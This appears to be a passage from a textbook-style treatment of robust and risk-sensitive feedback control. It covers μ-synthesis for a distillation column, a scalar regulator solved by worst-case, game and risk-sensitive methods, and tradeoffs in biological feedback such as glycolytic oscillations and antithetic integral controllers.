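### D–K iteration

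μ tests a given controller. To find a controller that minimizes the peak of μ, engineers use D–K iteration, named after the scaling D and the letter K that many authors use for the controller. It minimizes the upper bound by alternating between the two:

1. Choose an initial scaling D, usually the identity matrix.
2. Hold D fixed and compute the H-infinity controller for the scaled system.
3. Hold the controller fixed and find the D that minimizes the largest singular value of DMD⁻¹ at each of a set of frequencies.
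4. Fit stable transfer functions to these values of D and return to step 2, until the peak stops falling.

Morari and Kraus apply this to the column. The first H-infinity controller has six state variables and achieves a norm of 1.182. The norm falls to 1.024 after one scaling step and to 1.019 after a second. The starting point is favourable because their model multiplies all the plant's gains by 100, a change of units that already acts as a scaling. The second controller has 22 state variables because the fitted scalings add 16 to the original six.

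Each step optimizes D or the controller while the other stays fixed, which does not guarantee the best combination. Morari and Kraus say that the method often works well but that no direct way to compute a μ-optimal controller was known.

The procedure is now available in standard software. MATLAB's musyn function also computes the bound on a grid of frequencies, so it could miss a narrow peak between two grid points. An open-source Python package, dkpy, runs the iteration on an example from Skogestad's textbook. According to its documentation, the example is numerically challenging and may cause solver errors.

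### The price of robustness

The table gives the peak values that Skogestad and colleagues calculated. A controller meets a requirement if the value is below 1.

| Inputs and controller | Nominal performance | Robust stability | Robust performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflux and boilup: inverting, gain 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 5.78 |
| Reflux and boilup: inverting, gain 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 3.29 |
| Reflux and boilup: two separate loops | 1.50 | 1.39 | 1.70 |
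| Reflux and boilup: μ-optimal | 0.79 | 0.72 | 1.06 |
| Distillate and boilup: inverting, gain 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Distillate and boilup: inverting, gain 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.63 |

The inverting controller passes the first two tests easily but fails the third by a wide margin. A μ of 5.78 means that it would meet the specification if the allowed errors and the performance demands were both 5.78 times smaller, so it would tolerate actuator errors of only about 3.5%. Performance with full-size errors is worse than this figure suggests. Morari and Kraus find that the weighted sensitivity can then reach 45, where the specification allows 1.

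Reducing the controller's gain to a fifth lowers μ to 3.29, which Skogestad and colleagues found to be the best value for this type of controller. Slowing the loop does not solve the problem, because the controller still makes large moves in the weak direction.

The μ-optimal controller just misses the specification, with a μ value of 1.06. Its condition number at low frequencies is 2.1, so it compensates for only a little of the plant's directionality. Its nominal performance is 0.79, which is worse than the inverting controller's 0.50. No controller can get below 0.50, because the weight is at least 0.5 and |S| approaches 1 at high frequencies.

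The performance weight lets us convert these numbers to response times. For slow changes, the weight is approximately 0.05/s, so a loop with a time constant of τ minutes has a weighted sensitivity of 0.05τ. The two separate loops have a value of 1.50 because they need 30 minutes in the weak direction. The μ-optimal loop's value of 0.79 limits its slowest response to about 16 minutes, while the inverting controller takes 1.4 minutes on the nominal model. If the model is exact, the μ-optimal loop is therefore up to eleven times slower than the inverting controller in the weak direction, but its worst case almost meets the specification.

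### Errors in describing the errors

For the column with reflux and boilup as inputs, Skogestad and colleagues got the same μ whether they allowed any Δ or only a diagonal one. The lost performance in this case is therefore not due to conservatism from ignoring the structure of Δ.

The structure of Δ matters greatly when the distillate (top product) flow replaces the reflux as an input. For the inverting controller with a gain of 0.7, a diagonal Δ gives a μ of 0.97, while an unrestricted Δ gives about 4.1. A designer who used the unrestricted set would therefore reject a controller that meets the specification. That set includes errors in which a change in boilup disturbs the distillate flow, and independent valves do not produce such errors.

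The effect can be extreme for errors in the model's four gains. If each gain could vary independently, errors of 0.7% would make the weak direction disappear, and no controller could then eliminate steady-state errors for every plant in the set. But the gains of a real column vary together, and Skogestad and colleagues knew on physical grounds that the weak direction would not vanish. Using a single shared error instead, they could allow a variation of 35%, and the μ-optimal controller's value rose only from 1.06 to 1.24.

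A wrong description of the errors can also be too optimistic. Modeling the same 20% errors at the column's outputs instead of its inputs lowers the original inverting controller's μ from 5.78 to 0.96. An engineer who made this mistake would accept a controller that fails in practice.

The actuator test also does not cover errors in the controller's own coefficients. The inverting controller depends on the four numbers in G⁻¹. If each is wrong by just over 0.7% in the least favourable direction, the matrix's determinant changes sign and the loop becomes unstable. With errors of 1%, a deviation doubles every 2.6 minutes, although the same loop remains stable for any positive actuator gains. The μ-optimal controller is much less sensitive to coefficient errors. At low frequencies, it would lose control of one direction only with an error of about 48% of its largest gain. In this example, the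 fragility comes from inverting an ill-conditioned plant, and the optimization removes most of it.

### From the example to real columns

Skogestad and colleagues chose a crude model to show the effect clearly. Skogestad and Morari (1988) used a more realistic model in *LV-Control of a high-purity distillation column* and again found that actuator errors make a controller based on the steady-state inverse unacceptable. They also found that controlling the logarithms of the compositions greatly reduces the effect of the column's nonlinearity.

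*The specification and purpose of a controller design case study* reports that the 1988 results raised questions about the usefulness of H-infinity methods for such columns, and it turned the model into a common test problem for comparing design methods. Simple controllers can also do better than they did in the original example. *Mu-Optimal LV-Control of Distillation Columns* (Skogestad and Lundström, 1990) studied seven columns and concluded that separate loops may give acceptable robust performance if measurement delays are not too long.

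Skogestad and colleagues saw the μ-optimal controller mainly as a benchmark for what any linear controller could achieve on a given plant. They did not expect engineers to install μ-optimal controllers very often, because many practical requirements are hard to express as weights.

The benchmark results suggest controlling this column with distillate and boilup instead of reflux and boilup. With these inputs, a plain inverting controller reaches a μ of 0.63, well below the best value found with reflux and boilup. The plant is still ill-conditioned, with a condition number of 70.8, but one valve now controls the strong direction and the other the weak one. A large change in boilup therefore no longer disturbs the balance between the products, even if the change is 20% off. The calculation assumes that the reflux responds instantly when the distillate flow changes, so it leaves out the lag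 in a real column, where the liquid level in the condenser has to change first.

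## A scalar regulator: worst-case, risk-sensitive and game formulations compared

H-infinity design for the distillation column needed a computer, but for a plant with a single state the calculation takes a few lines. Consider

dx/dt = x + u + w,

where x is the state, u the control and w a disturbance. The plant has an unstable pole at 1, the controller measures x exactly, and the cost is the integral of x² + u². A designer can arrive at the same controller by limiting the worst-case gain, by playing a game against an adversary who chooses w, or by treating w as random noise and being averse to risk.

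### A game against the disturbance

Suppose the adversary wants to raise the cost but has to pay γ²w² for the disturbance. The controller then minimizes, and the adversary maximizes,

∫₀^∞ (x² + u² − γ²w²) dt.

Let P be a positive number that satisfies

2P − P²(1 − 1/γ²) + 1 = 0.

Adding d(Px²)/dt = 2Px(x + u + w) to the integrand and completing the squares shows that, if the state starts at x₀ and ends at zero, the integral equals

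Px₀² + ∫(u + Px)² dt − γ²∫(w − Px/γ²)² dt.

The controller's best choice is u = −Px, which makes the first square zero, and the adversary's is w = Px/γ². Neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. If the state starts at zero and the controller uses u = −Px, the whole expression is at most zero, so the combined energy of x and u is at most γ² times the energy of w. This controller therefore also solves the H-infinity problem of keeping the gain from w to the pair (x, u) below γ.

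This reasoning involves no probabilities. In *Robust Properties of Risk–Sensitive Control*, Dupuis, James and Petersen (2000) cite Başar and Bernhard's 1995 book on such games for the general bound, which holds regardless of the disturbance's statistics.

For γ above 1, the quadratic equation has exactly one positive solution P, which the table lists for four values of γ. The nominal cost, defined as the average of x² + u² when w is white noise of intensity 1, is (1 + P²)/(2(P − 1)). The worst-case gain is √(1 + P²)/(P − 1).

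| γ | Gain P | Nominal cost | Worst-case gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 2.41 | 2.41 | 1.85 |
| 2 | 3.10 | 2.53 | 1.55 |
| 1.2 | 7.01 | 4.17 | 1.18 |
| 1.05 | 22.0 | 11.5 | 1.05 |

At γ = ∞ the penalty on disturbances is infinite, so the adversary applies none and the controller is the ordinary LQR regulator. Lowering γ to 2 cuts the worst-case gain by 16% and raises the nominal cost by only 5%, because the cost curve is flat near its minimum. The step from 2 to 1.2 cuts the gain by another 24% but raises the cost by 65%, and the last step cuts the gain by 11% but nearly triples the cost.

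γ is only an upper bound on the worst-case gain. The LQR regulator, with a worst-case gain of 1.85, already meets the bound for γ = 2, so the game produces a more cautious controller than the bound requires.

The disturbance can also represent an error in the model. If the true plant has w = δ₁x + δ₂u, the loop stays stable as long as √(δ₁² + δ₂²) is below the inverse of the worst-case gain. That limit is 0.54 for the LQR regulator, 0.64 for γ = 2 and 0.85 for γ = 1.2. *Robust Policy Optimization in Continuous-time Mixed H2/H∞ Stochastic Control* (2022) gives the general version, where the error can be any stable system with a gain of at most 1/γ.

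At γ = 1 the equation gives P = −1/2, and below 1 it has no positive solution either. No controller can bring the gain below 1, even if it is nonlinear or knows the disturbance in advance, because if x starts at zero, it can return to zero only if the integral of e^(−t)(u + w) is zero. For the disturbance w = e^(−t), the lowest-energy control that achieves this is u = −e^(−t), which has as much energy as the disturbance. For linear controllers, this limit also follows from the interpolation constraint T(1) = 1.

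### The same gain from aversion to risk

Jacobson (1973), in *Optimal stochastic linear systems with exponential performance criteria*, kept the disturbance random and changed the cost instead. He minimized the expected value of an exponential of the quadratic cost, so that rare expensive runs count far more than their share. For the scalar plant with white noise of intensity 1, a long-run version of this criterion is

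J = lim (2γ²/T) log E exp[(1/(2γ²)) ∫₀^T (x² + u²) dt] as T → ∞.

When γ is large, the risk-sensitive cost is close to the average cost plus a penalty of 1/(4γ²) times the variance per unit time of the accumulated cost.

To minimize J, assume that starting at x instead of zero multiplies the expectation by exp[Px²/(2γ²)]. The Bellman equation, which balances the cost now against the expected cost later, is then

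J = min over u of [x² + u² + 2Px(x + u) + P²x²/γ² + P].

The minimum is at u = −Px. The right side must be the same for every x, so the x² terms must cancel, which gives the same equation for P as the game and leaves J = P. The term P²x²/γ² comes from the effect of noise on an exponential. In the game, the same term is what the adversary gains from the best disturbance after subtracting the penalty on that disturbance.

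The next table evaluates the first three gains by the ordinary average cost and by J for two values of γ.

| Gain | Average cost | J for γ = 2 | J for γ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.41 | 2.41 | 3.49 | infinite |
| 3.10 | 2.53 | 3.10 | infinite |
| 7.01 | 4.17 | 4.62 | 7.01 |

Each gain is the best in one column, so the robust controllers are also optimal, but for different criteria from LQR. Calling LQR "optimal" and the others "robust" hides this.

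The infinite entries come from the worst-case gain. If |G(jω)| is the gain from w to (x, u) at frequency ω, then

J = −(γ²/π) ∫₀^∞ ln(1 − |G(jω)|²/γ²) dω.

For large γ, the right side approaches (1/π) ∫|G|² dω, the ordinary average cost. As γ falls, frequencies where |G| is high get more weight, and J is infinite if the peak of |G| exceeds γ. The LQR's peak is 1.85, so its J is infinite at γ = 1.2.

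Glover and Doyle (1988), in *Relations between H∞ and risk sensitive controllers*, established the connection for linear plants in general. Of the many controllers that keep the H-infinity norm below a given γ, the one that maximizes an entropy integral is the steady-state optimal controller for the exponential cost. For the scalar plant, this integral is −J up to a constant factor. *Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design* (2021) restates the result to include games, with an equivalent exponential-cost problem and an equivalent zero-sum game for every γ above the lowest achievable level.

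Jacobson noticed that his controller depends on the noise intensity, whereas LQR does not. If the noise intensity doubles while the exponent stays at the value for γ = 2, the feedback gain rises from 3.10 to 4.45. He also solved the problem with the opposite sign, which corresponds to a cooperative game. The resulting risk-seeking controller acts as if the disturbance would help reduce the cost. In the scalar example, its feedback gain would be 2.0, with a nominal cost of 2.5 and a worst-case gain of 2.24, both worse than LQR's.

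### The entropy identity

Why should an aversion to risk lead to the same controller as an adversary? The link is an identity about probability distributions. Let p be the model's distribution over outcomes, q another distribution, and X a cost. The relative entropy D(q‖p) is the average of log(q/p) under q. It is zero if q = p and positive otherwise. The identity is

log E_p[e^X] = max over q of {E_q[X] − D(q‖p)}.

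To prove it, let q* be the distribution that multiplies the probability of each outcome by e^X and rescales the total to 1. Substituting q* into the definition of relative entropy gives

E_q[X] − D(q‖p) = log E_p[e^X] − D(q‖q*).

The last term reaches its minimum, zero, when q = q*. *InFlow* (2026), a paper on seasonal energy storage, describes the logarithm of an expected exponential as a worst case with an entropy penalty.

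Let X be the cost divided by 2γ². Multiplying the identity by 2γ² then shows that the exponential criterion is the highest value an adversary can reach, by distorting the model, of the expected cost minus 2γ² times the relative entropy. Dupuis and his co-authors show that when the noise is white, the adversary can only add a drift v to it. The relative entropy is then half the expected integral of v², so the penalty is γ² times the expected integral of v², the same as in the game.

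For γ = 2, the adversary adds a push of 0.77x, so the uncontrolled plant appears to diverge at a rate of 1.77 instead of 1. This raises the controller's average cost from 2.53 to 4.00. Subtracting the penalty on the adversary's push, about 0.9, gives J = 3.10.

Relative entropy also indicates whether such an adversary is plausible, because it is the expected log-likelihood ratio between the distorted model and the original. At γ = 2, relative entropy grows by 0.11 per second, so ten seconds of data would typically favour the distorted model by only about 3 to 1 if that model were true. At γ = 1.2, it grows by 5.2 per second, and one second of data would typically give odds of about 180 to 1. An engineer who has watched the loop run for a few seconds could rule out the second adversary's model, and so has little reason to give up performance to protect against it.

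### Noisy measurements and two Riccati equations

So far the controller has measured x exactly. Whittle (1981) extended Jacobson's approach to noisy measurements and found that the optimal control is still linear and that a version of the Kalman filter supplies the estimate of x. For H-infinity control, *State-Space Solutions to Standard H2 and H∞ Control Problems* (Doyle, Glover, Khargonekar and Francis, 1989) gave a similarly simple solution. Earlier methods needed several Riccati equations of increasing size and produced very complicated controllers.

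In a slightly simplified form, their plant is

dx/dt = Ax + B₁w + B₂u, y = C₂x + v,

and the cost is |C₁x|² + |u|². The adversary now chooses both w and the sensor noise v. The two Riccati equations are

A′X + XA + X(B₁B₁′/γ² − B₂B₂′)X + C₁′C₁ = 0
AY + YA′ + Y(C₁′C₁/γ² − C₂′C₂)Y + B₁B₁′ = 0,

where a prime denotes the transpose. The first belongs to control with the full state measured, and the second to estimation. A controller that keeps the worst-case gain below γ exists exactly when both equations have stabilizing solutions with no negative eigenvalues and the largest eigenvalue of XY is below γ². If γ goes to infinity, the terms with 1/γ² disappear and the result is the LQG controller.

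For the scalar plant with y = x + v, both equations reduce to the earlier one, so X = Y = P. The last condition becomes P < γ, which holds only when γ exceeds 1 + √3, about 2.73. Measuring the state with this noisy sensor raises the lowest achievable gain from 1 to 2.73. At γ = 2 each equation has a good solution by itself, but the last condition fails because P is 3.10. The LQG controller for this plant has a worst-case gain of 5.4, about twice the minimum.

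Doyle and his co-authors also explain how the controller combines the two solutions. In LQG control, the estimate does not depend on how the controller will use it. Here the controller finds the worst-case current state by weighing each state's future cost against the disturbance needed to produce it, given the measurements. It then acts as if it had measured that state exactly. This is the modified certainty equivalence that Whittle had found for risk-sensitive control. In the scalar example with γ = 4, the controller acts as if the state were 69% further from zero than its filter's estimate.

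### Hansen and Sargent's use of the equivalence

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent use these results to describe people who make decisions with a model they do not fully trust. *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2004) shows that one can represent the same caution as greater aversion to risk, as pessimistic beliefs, or as a game with a malevolent opponent. The researchers value the equivalence partly because some of these problems are easier to solve and others easier to interpret.

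For the scalar plant with γ = 2, the gain of 3.10 is optimal under a pessimistic belief constructed by Hansen and his co-authors. The decision maker expects a push of 0.77X, where X is a separate variable that their own actions cannot influence. X starts at the same value as x and follows the path that x takes under the robust rule. The best response is u = −2.41x − 0.68X, where the first term is the ordinary LQR control and the second corrects for the expected push. Since X and x coincide, the total gain is 3.10. Someone who believed instead that the plant itself diverges at a rate of 1.77 would choose a gain of 3.81.

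We can also limit the opponent in two ways, by penalizing relative entropy, as above, or by capping it at a fixed budget. *Distributionally Robust Rational Inattention* (2026) notes that the two versions agree when the penalty weight equals the budget's shadow price, the rate at which the cost rises as the budget grows. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) uses the same identity to train policies, and there too each budget corresponds to a single penalty weight.

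However, they agree only for one problem at a time. If the noise intensity in the scalar example doubles while the penalty per unit of entropy stays fixed, the gain rises from 3.10 to 4.45, as it does with Jacobson's controller. With a fixed limit on entropy per second, the gain stays at 3.10, because the multiplier on that limit doubles along with the noise intensity. An economist who wants to predict how people will respond to a more volatile environment therefore has to decide whether they hold the penalty or the limit fixed, and cannot infer this from their behaviour in the old environment.

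### Where the equivalence stops

Even in the linear case, the parameters are easy to confuse. Whittle's θ is negative for a risk-averse controller, while in *Equivalence Between Continuous-Time Risk-Sensitive Control and Rényi Divergence Minimization* (2026) it is positive. For Hansen and his co-authors, θ is the penalty on distorting the model, so a larger θ means less caution. The table converts γ = 2 into each convention, for white noise of intensity 1 and the cost x² + u².

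| Source | Symbol | No risk aversion at | Value for γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doyle and colleagues | γ | ∞ | 2 |
| Whittle | θ | 0 | −1/4 |
| *Equivalence Between Continuous-Time Risk-Sensitive Control and Rényi Divergence Minimization* | θ | 0 | 1/8 |
| Hansen and colleagues | θ | ∞ | 8 |

*Regret Bounds for Episodic Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2024) uses γ for the degree of risk aversion, where γ = 0 is risk-neutral. The paper also points out that performance guarantees for H-infinity and risk-sensitive control are not directly comparable, because H-infinity control assumes a worst case while risk-sensitive control assumes a noise distribution and an attitude to risk.

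With nonlinear plants, the risk-sensitive controller and the controller from the noise-free game usually differ. In the Bellman equation above, noise contributed the constant P, half the second derivative of Px², which does not affect the best u. If the cost of starting at x is not quadratic, its second derivative varies with x, and the controller must account for this. Dupuis and his co-authors describe how the two problems converge as the noise becomes small. The entropy identity holds at any noise level, but the game it produces contains random noise as well as the adversary. Certainty equivalence is also only approximate. James, Baras and Elliott (1994) describe Whittle's solution for nonlinear plants with noisy measurements as a small-noise approximation that is insightful but not rigorous.

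Dupuis and his co-authors point out that the adversary can make the true system differ from the model in its drift but not in its noise intensity. A continuous record of white noise, however short, determines its intensity exactly, so the relative entropy between two models with different intensities is infinite. Engineers who are unsure of the noise intensity need a different nominal model, and the paper constructs one for a simple case.

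The adversary can produce other errors, but the game doesn't account for their structure. Designers needed μ to do this for the column's two valves. A single robustness figure can also be misleading on the scalar plant, for example when the design neglects a delay between the controller and the actuator. The LQR regulator stays stable with a delay of up to 0.52 seconds, the controller for γ = 2 up to 0.42 seconds, and the controller for γ = 1.2 only up to 0.21 seconds. The γ = 1.2 controller tolerates the largest errors in the plant's coefficients but the shortest delay, because its high gain raises the loop's bandwidth. To guard against delays, the designer has to reduce the adversary's penalty for disturbing the plant at high frequencies, using a weight like the one for delays in the first section.

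## Sugar metabolism and molecular feedback: tradeoffs in evolved regulation

Living cells also regulate themselves through feedback, which evolved rather than being designed. Their chemistry can contain unstable poles and right-half-plane zeros, as a rear-steered bicycle does, and every molecule involved in regulation requires energy and material from the cell. The most studied example is glycolysis, the chain of reactions in which cells from bacteria to humans break down glucose to make ATP, the molecule that powers much of their other chemistry. Concentrations in this chain can oscillate in yeast under constant conditions, a discovery that *The return of metabolism*, a review of glycolysis, traces to the 1960s. *Glycolytic Oscillations and Limits on Robust Efficiency* (Chandra, Buzi and Doyle, 2011) argues that the oscillations are a side effect of a tradeoff between robustness and efficiency.

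### Spending ATP to make ATP

Glycolysis consumes two molecules of ATP per molecule of glucose in its early steps and produces four in its later ones. The model has two variables: y is the amount of ATP and x is the amount of all the intermediate products together. The enzyme phosphofructokinase (PFK) drives the first reaction at a rate v₁, and pyruvate kinase (PK) drives the second at a rate v₂. The rest of the cell uses ATP at a rate 1 + δ, where δ is a change in demand. The two equations are

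dx/dt = v₁ − v₂
dy/dt = −qv₁ + (q + 1)v₂ − (1 + δ),

with v₁ = 2y^a/(1 + y^(2h)) and v₂ = 2kx/(1 + y^(2g)).

Here q is the ATP invested for each net ATP gained, so q = 1 when two molecules go in and four come out, and k is the speed of the second reaction, which grows with the amount of enzyme. ATP is a raw material for the first reaction, so it speeds up PFK with strength a. As a regulator, it also inhibits PFK with strength h and PK with strength g. In these units, the normal steady state is y = 1 and x = 1/k.

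When demand rises, ATP falls and PFK speeds up in response. The faster first reaction immediately consumes more ATP, and the cell gets it back only after the intermediates pass through the second reaction. ATP therefore falls further before it recovers, which is the wrong-way response of a right-half-plane zero.

If a controller held ATP exactly at 1, the second equation would require v₁ = [(q + 1)kx − 1]/q, and the first would become dx/dt = (kx − 1)/q. Any deviation of x from 1/k would then grow as exp(kt/q), so the intermediates would pile up or run out while ATP stayed constant. This growth rate is the zero, z = k/q, which disappears only if the pathway invests no ATP.

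There is also an unstable pole, because without inhibition, more ATP makes PFK run faster, which eventually produces still more ATP. For a = q = 1, g = 0 and k = 3, the pole is at p = 0.65 and the zero is at z = 3.

### Weak and strong feedback

For small deviations, the steady state is stable exactly when

0 < h − a < [k + g(1 + q)]/q.

Inhibition must be strong enough to overcome the unstable pole, but not so strong that the wrong-way response causes oscillation. If demand changes permanently by δ, ATP settles δ/(h − a) away from its normal level. Stronger inhibition reduces this error, but the stability condition limits h, so the error relative to δ always exceeds q/[k + g(1 + q)].

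Chandra and colleagues ran the full model at h = 2, 3 and 4. The table gives results for small deviations at the same values of h, with a = q = 1, g = 0 and k = 3. The second and third columns show how ATP responds to a permanent 10% rise in demand. The fourth shows how far ATP swings when demand varies by 10% in each direction at the frequency that affects ATP most.

| Inhibition h | Lasting fall in ATP | Largest fall | Worst swing | Ms |
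|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 11% | 11% | 2.6 |
| 3 | 5% | 8.5% | 16% | 5.4 |
| 4 | 3.3% on average | 8%, repeatedly | unlimited | infinite |

At h = 2, a disturbance has almost vanished after one cycle. At h = 3, a quarter of it remains, so ATP oscillates several times before settling. At h = 4, the oscillation never dies out.

Any linear controller that measures ATP and acts on PFK must have an Ms of at least (z + p)/(z − p), or 1.55, by the bound for a plant with a pole and a zero. With constant inhibition, the lowest possible Ms is about 2.2, at h = 1.5, where the lasting error is twice the change in demand. The limit on the lasting error applies only if the inhibition is constant. A controller with its own internal dynamics could bring that error to zero, but the limit on Ms would remain.

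This loop has relative degree 1, as does 9/(s + 1), for which feedback could reduce disturbances at all frequencies. But here a faster PFK initially lowers ATP, which reverses the sign of the extra term that relative degree 1 adds to Bode's integral. The integral of ln|S| becomes π(p + qh/2), so stronger inhibition increases the unavoidable total amplification.

### The cost in enzymes

A cell can partly escape this tradeoff by changing its enzymes. Doubling k from 3 to 6 halves the smallest possible lasting error and lowers the bound on Ms from 1.55 to 1.30, but it requires more of the enzymes, or better ones. Inhibiting PK as well, with g = 1, raises the highest stable h from 4 to 6 and lowers the bound from 1.55 to 1.37, but it requires a more complex enzyme.

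Inhibition of PK can also keep the pathway stable for every value of k. With a = q = 1, it does so as long as h − 1 lies between 0 and 2g. Chandra and colleagues say that most estimates of h and g fall in this range. A cell could then vary its enzyme levels widely, or have them vary at random, without starting to oscillate.

They therefore read oscillation as a by-product, "neither directly purposeful nor an evolutionary accident". For a given amount of enzyme, the lasting error is smallest at the boundary where oscillation begins, so a pathway that holds ATP steady with little enzyme will be close to that boundary.

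The limit also holds without linearization. *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Autocatalytic Pathways* (2017) derives a lower bound on the worst-case gain from disturbances in the nonlinear model. The limit depends on where the controller acts and what it measures. Chandra and colleagues found that regulation by the intermediates can relax the constraints, but this again reduces efficiency.

### Yeast experiments

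To test the idea, Chandra and colleagues tried to create the worst case in baker's yeast. They grew the cells on ethanol, starved them briefly and then switched them abruptly to glucose without oxygen. Cells grown on ethanol contained less of the enzymes for the intermediate reactions than cells grown on glucose, which should lower k. The researchers tracked each cell's metabolism by measuring the fluorescence of NADH, a molecule that takes part in glycolysis.

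In some of these cells the fluorescence fluctuated before settling, roughly as in the model with k between 1 and 3. Cells grown on glucose showed no such fluctuations, which resembles the model at k = 5. None of the cells oscillated persistently under any condition the researchers tested.

The agreement is qualitative. The experiment measured enzyme concentrations but not k, and it did not relate the lasting fall in ATP to a known change in demand. It therefore did not test the stability condition or the bound on Ms. The fluctuations had about the same period as the 36-second oscillations in earlier experiments with dense yeast suspensions, but the model uses normalized time and does not predict a period in seconds.

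Chandra and colleagues also wrote that biochemists had seen spontaneous sustained oscillations only in cell extracts and dense suspensions, never in isolated cells. They took this as a sign that intact cells have evolved away from the fragile range. *Desynchronisation of Glycolytic Oscillations in Yeast Cell Populations* (Weber, Prokazov and colleagues, 2012) later reported that individual cells of another yeast strain oscillated even at 100,000 cells per millilitre. The population as a whole appeared steady below a million cells per millilitre because the cells were out of step and their oscillations averaged out.

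*Emergence of collective oscillations in adaptive cells* notes that many studies found that cells in dilute suspensions oscillate at their own frequencies, but another found that individual and collective oscillations disappear together. The paper's model can produce both outcomes.

*Reconstruction of a Self-sustaining System of Oscillating Glycolytic Reactions in Artificial Microreactors* lists what yeast extracts need to oscillate. The cells must use up their glucose and switch to ethanol, then starve, and the extract must receive sugar at a constant rate. The first two steps resemble the preparation Chandra and colleagues chose to lower k. The procedure is consistent with their theory, though it changes many things in a cell besides k.

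Oscillations may also have uses. *Modelling chronotaxicity of cellular energy metabolism* cites evidence that they help to keep the ratio of ATP to its spent form, ADP, high. In the model of insulin-producing cells in *Glucose Oscillations Can Activate an Endogenous Oscillator in Pancreatic Islets*, glycolytic oscillations with a period of about five minutes cause bursts of electrical activity. These oscillations arise by a different mechanism, in which PFK's own product activates the enzyme. A use in one type of cell does not explain why oscillations arose in yeast, but it is evidence against treating every glycolytic oscillation as a by-product.

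### Integral feedback in swimming bacteria

Inhibition of constant strength leaves a lasting error in ATP. An integral controller removes such errors because its output keeps changing until the error is zero. In *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000) identified this mechanism in how bacteria find food.

A swimming bacterium alternates between straight runs and tumbles that turn it in a random direction. When it meets more of an attractive nutrient, its receptors become less active and it tumbles less, so it keeps moving in the same direction. If the concentration then stays constant, the tumbling rate returns to its earlier value within minutes, so the bacterium can respond to the next change. Biologists call an exact return perfect adaptation.

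The bacterium stores the correction in methyl groups attached to its receptors, which make the receptors more active. One enzyme adds them at a constant rate R. Another removes them, but only from active receptors, at a rate BA, where A is the receptors' activity. The number m of methyl groups therefore obeys

dm/dt = R − BA.

This makes m the integral of the difference between a set point and the activity. If the nutrient lowers A, fewer methyl groups come off, and m rises until A returns to R/B. That value does not depend on the nutrient concentration or the strength of the receptors' response.

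The steady tumbling rate does depend on the amounts of the two enzymes. If the cell makes twice as much of the first enzyme, the rate changes, but the cell still returns to the new rate after every stimulus. Yi and colleagues note that theory and experiments by Barkai, Alon, Surette and Leibler had already shown that precise adaptation survives large changes in protein levels and reaction rates. Integral feedback explains why the cell does not need to tune those quantities. But the explanation depends on structural assumptions. For example, the integration might no longer be exact if the first enzyme also responded to the receptors' activity or to m.

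Adaptation alone also does not prove that a circuit contains an integrator. *Dynamic response phenotypes and model discrimination in systems and synthetic biology* (2025) finds that a feedforward circuit, in which the input acts on the output along two opposing paths, adapts effectively over a wide range of inputs. It also finds that strong feedback without integration only reduces the dependence on the input from linear to a square root.

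### A controller made of two molecules

Briat, Gupta and Khammash (2014), in *Antithetic Integral Feedback ensures robust perfect adaptation in noisy biomolecular networks*, proposed an integral controller that biologists could build into a cell. It consists of two types of molecule, Z₁ and Z₂, that neutralize each other when they meet. The cell makes Z₁ at a constant rate μ and Z₂ at a rate θx, where x is the amount of the protein to be regulated. Z₁ stimulates production of that protein. If η is the rate at which the two bind, then

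dz₁/dt = μ − ηz₁z₂
dz₂/dt = θx − ηz₁z₂.

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes the binding term and leaves d(z₁ − z₂)/dt = μ − θx. The difference z₁ − z₂ is therefore an integrator, and if the system settles, x must equal μ/θ.

In one simulation, a rate in the production of the protein suddenly doubled. The average over 8,000 simulated cells returned to the set point with the two-molecule controller, but not with simple inhibition. The controller's energy use is proportional to μ, so reducing μ saves energy. But keeping the same set point then requires a proportionally smaller θ, which weakens the loop and slows its response.

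Olsman, Baetica and colleagues (2018), in *Hard Limits and Performance Tradeoffs in a Class of Sequestration Feedback Systems*, worked out how fast such a loop can be. They consider a controller that acts through two steps, such as the production of messenger RNA (mRNA) and then of protein. Both species disappear at a rate γ, and K is the product of the three production rates around the loop. If Z₁ and Z₂ bind quickly, the loop transfer function is

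L = K/(s(s + γ)²),

and the loop is stable only if K < 2γ³. This limit does not depend on μ or η.

Correcting slow disturbances takes about γ²/K. When K is a quarter of its stability limit, this is two molecular lifetimes and Ms is 1.8. At half the limit, it is one lifetime and Ms is 3.4. At three quarters, Ms is 7.9. Olsman and colleagues describe this tradeoff between speed and robustness as one aspect of Bode's integral.

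Briat and his co-authors had proved that, for a broad class of stable networks, their controller reaches the set point whatever its parameters. This is compatible with the stability limit because the limit applies to smooth concentrations, while the proof covers random numbers of molecules and their average over many cells. A steady average can hide oscillations in individual cells, as Weber and colleagues' yeast shows. In the example of Briat and colleagues, however, single simulated cells behaved much the same on both sides of the limit.

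Growth also dilutes Z₁ and Z₂, which makes the integrator leak. If dilution at rate γ is all that removes any of the four species, L becomes K/(s + γ)³, and the loop is stable for K < 8γ³. |S| at zero frequency must therefore exceed 1/9, so at least 11% of a constant disturbance remains. If the mRNA and protein break down ten times as fast as growth dilutes the controller, this minimum drops to 4%, but the cell has to make both of them ten times as fast to keep the same amounts. *Guidelines for designing the antithetic feedback motif* (2020) gives tuning rules for combining stability with a small error when the controller molecules degrade and dilute. *Homeostatic controllers compensating for growth and perturbations* reports simulations in which one version of the controller could not keep up with exponential growth at all.

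Biologists have built circuits of this kind. *Making systems robust* (2019) reports that a team at ETH Zurich built an integral controller from scratch in *Escherichia coli*. *Boundedness of solutions in feedback systems with antithetic controllers* (2026) cites another in *Bacillus subtilis* that uses a protein involved in reading genes and a second protein that binds to it. These circuits show that the mechanism can work in living cells, but not how closely real cells follow the calculated limits. *Autonomous and Assisted Control for Synthetic Microbiology*, a review, still described the mechanism's prospects as dependent on solving technical problems of implementation.

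### The price of suppressing noise

Integral feedback keeps the average amount of a protein constant, but Modi, Dey and Singh (2021), in *Noise suppression in stochastic genetic circuits using PID controllers*, found that it has no effect on the noise that comes from random production of the protein. Proportional feedback reduces this noise but also makes the protein less responsive to the signals that should change its level.

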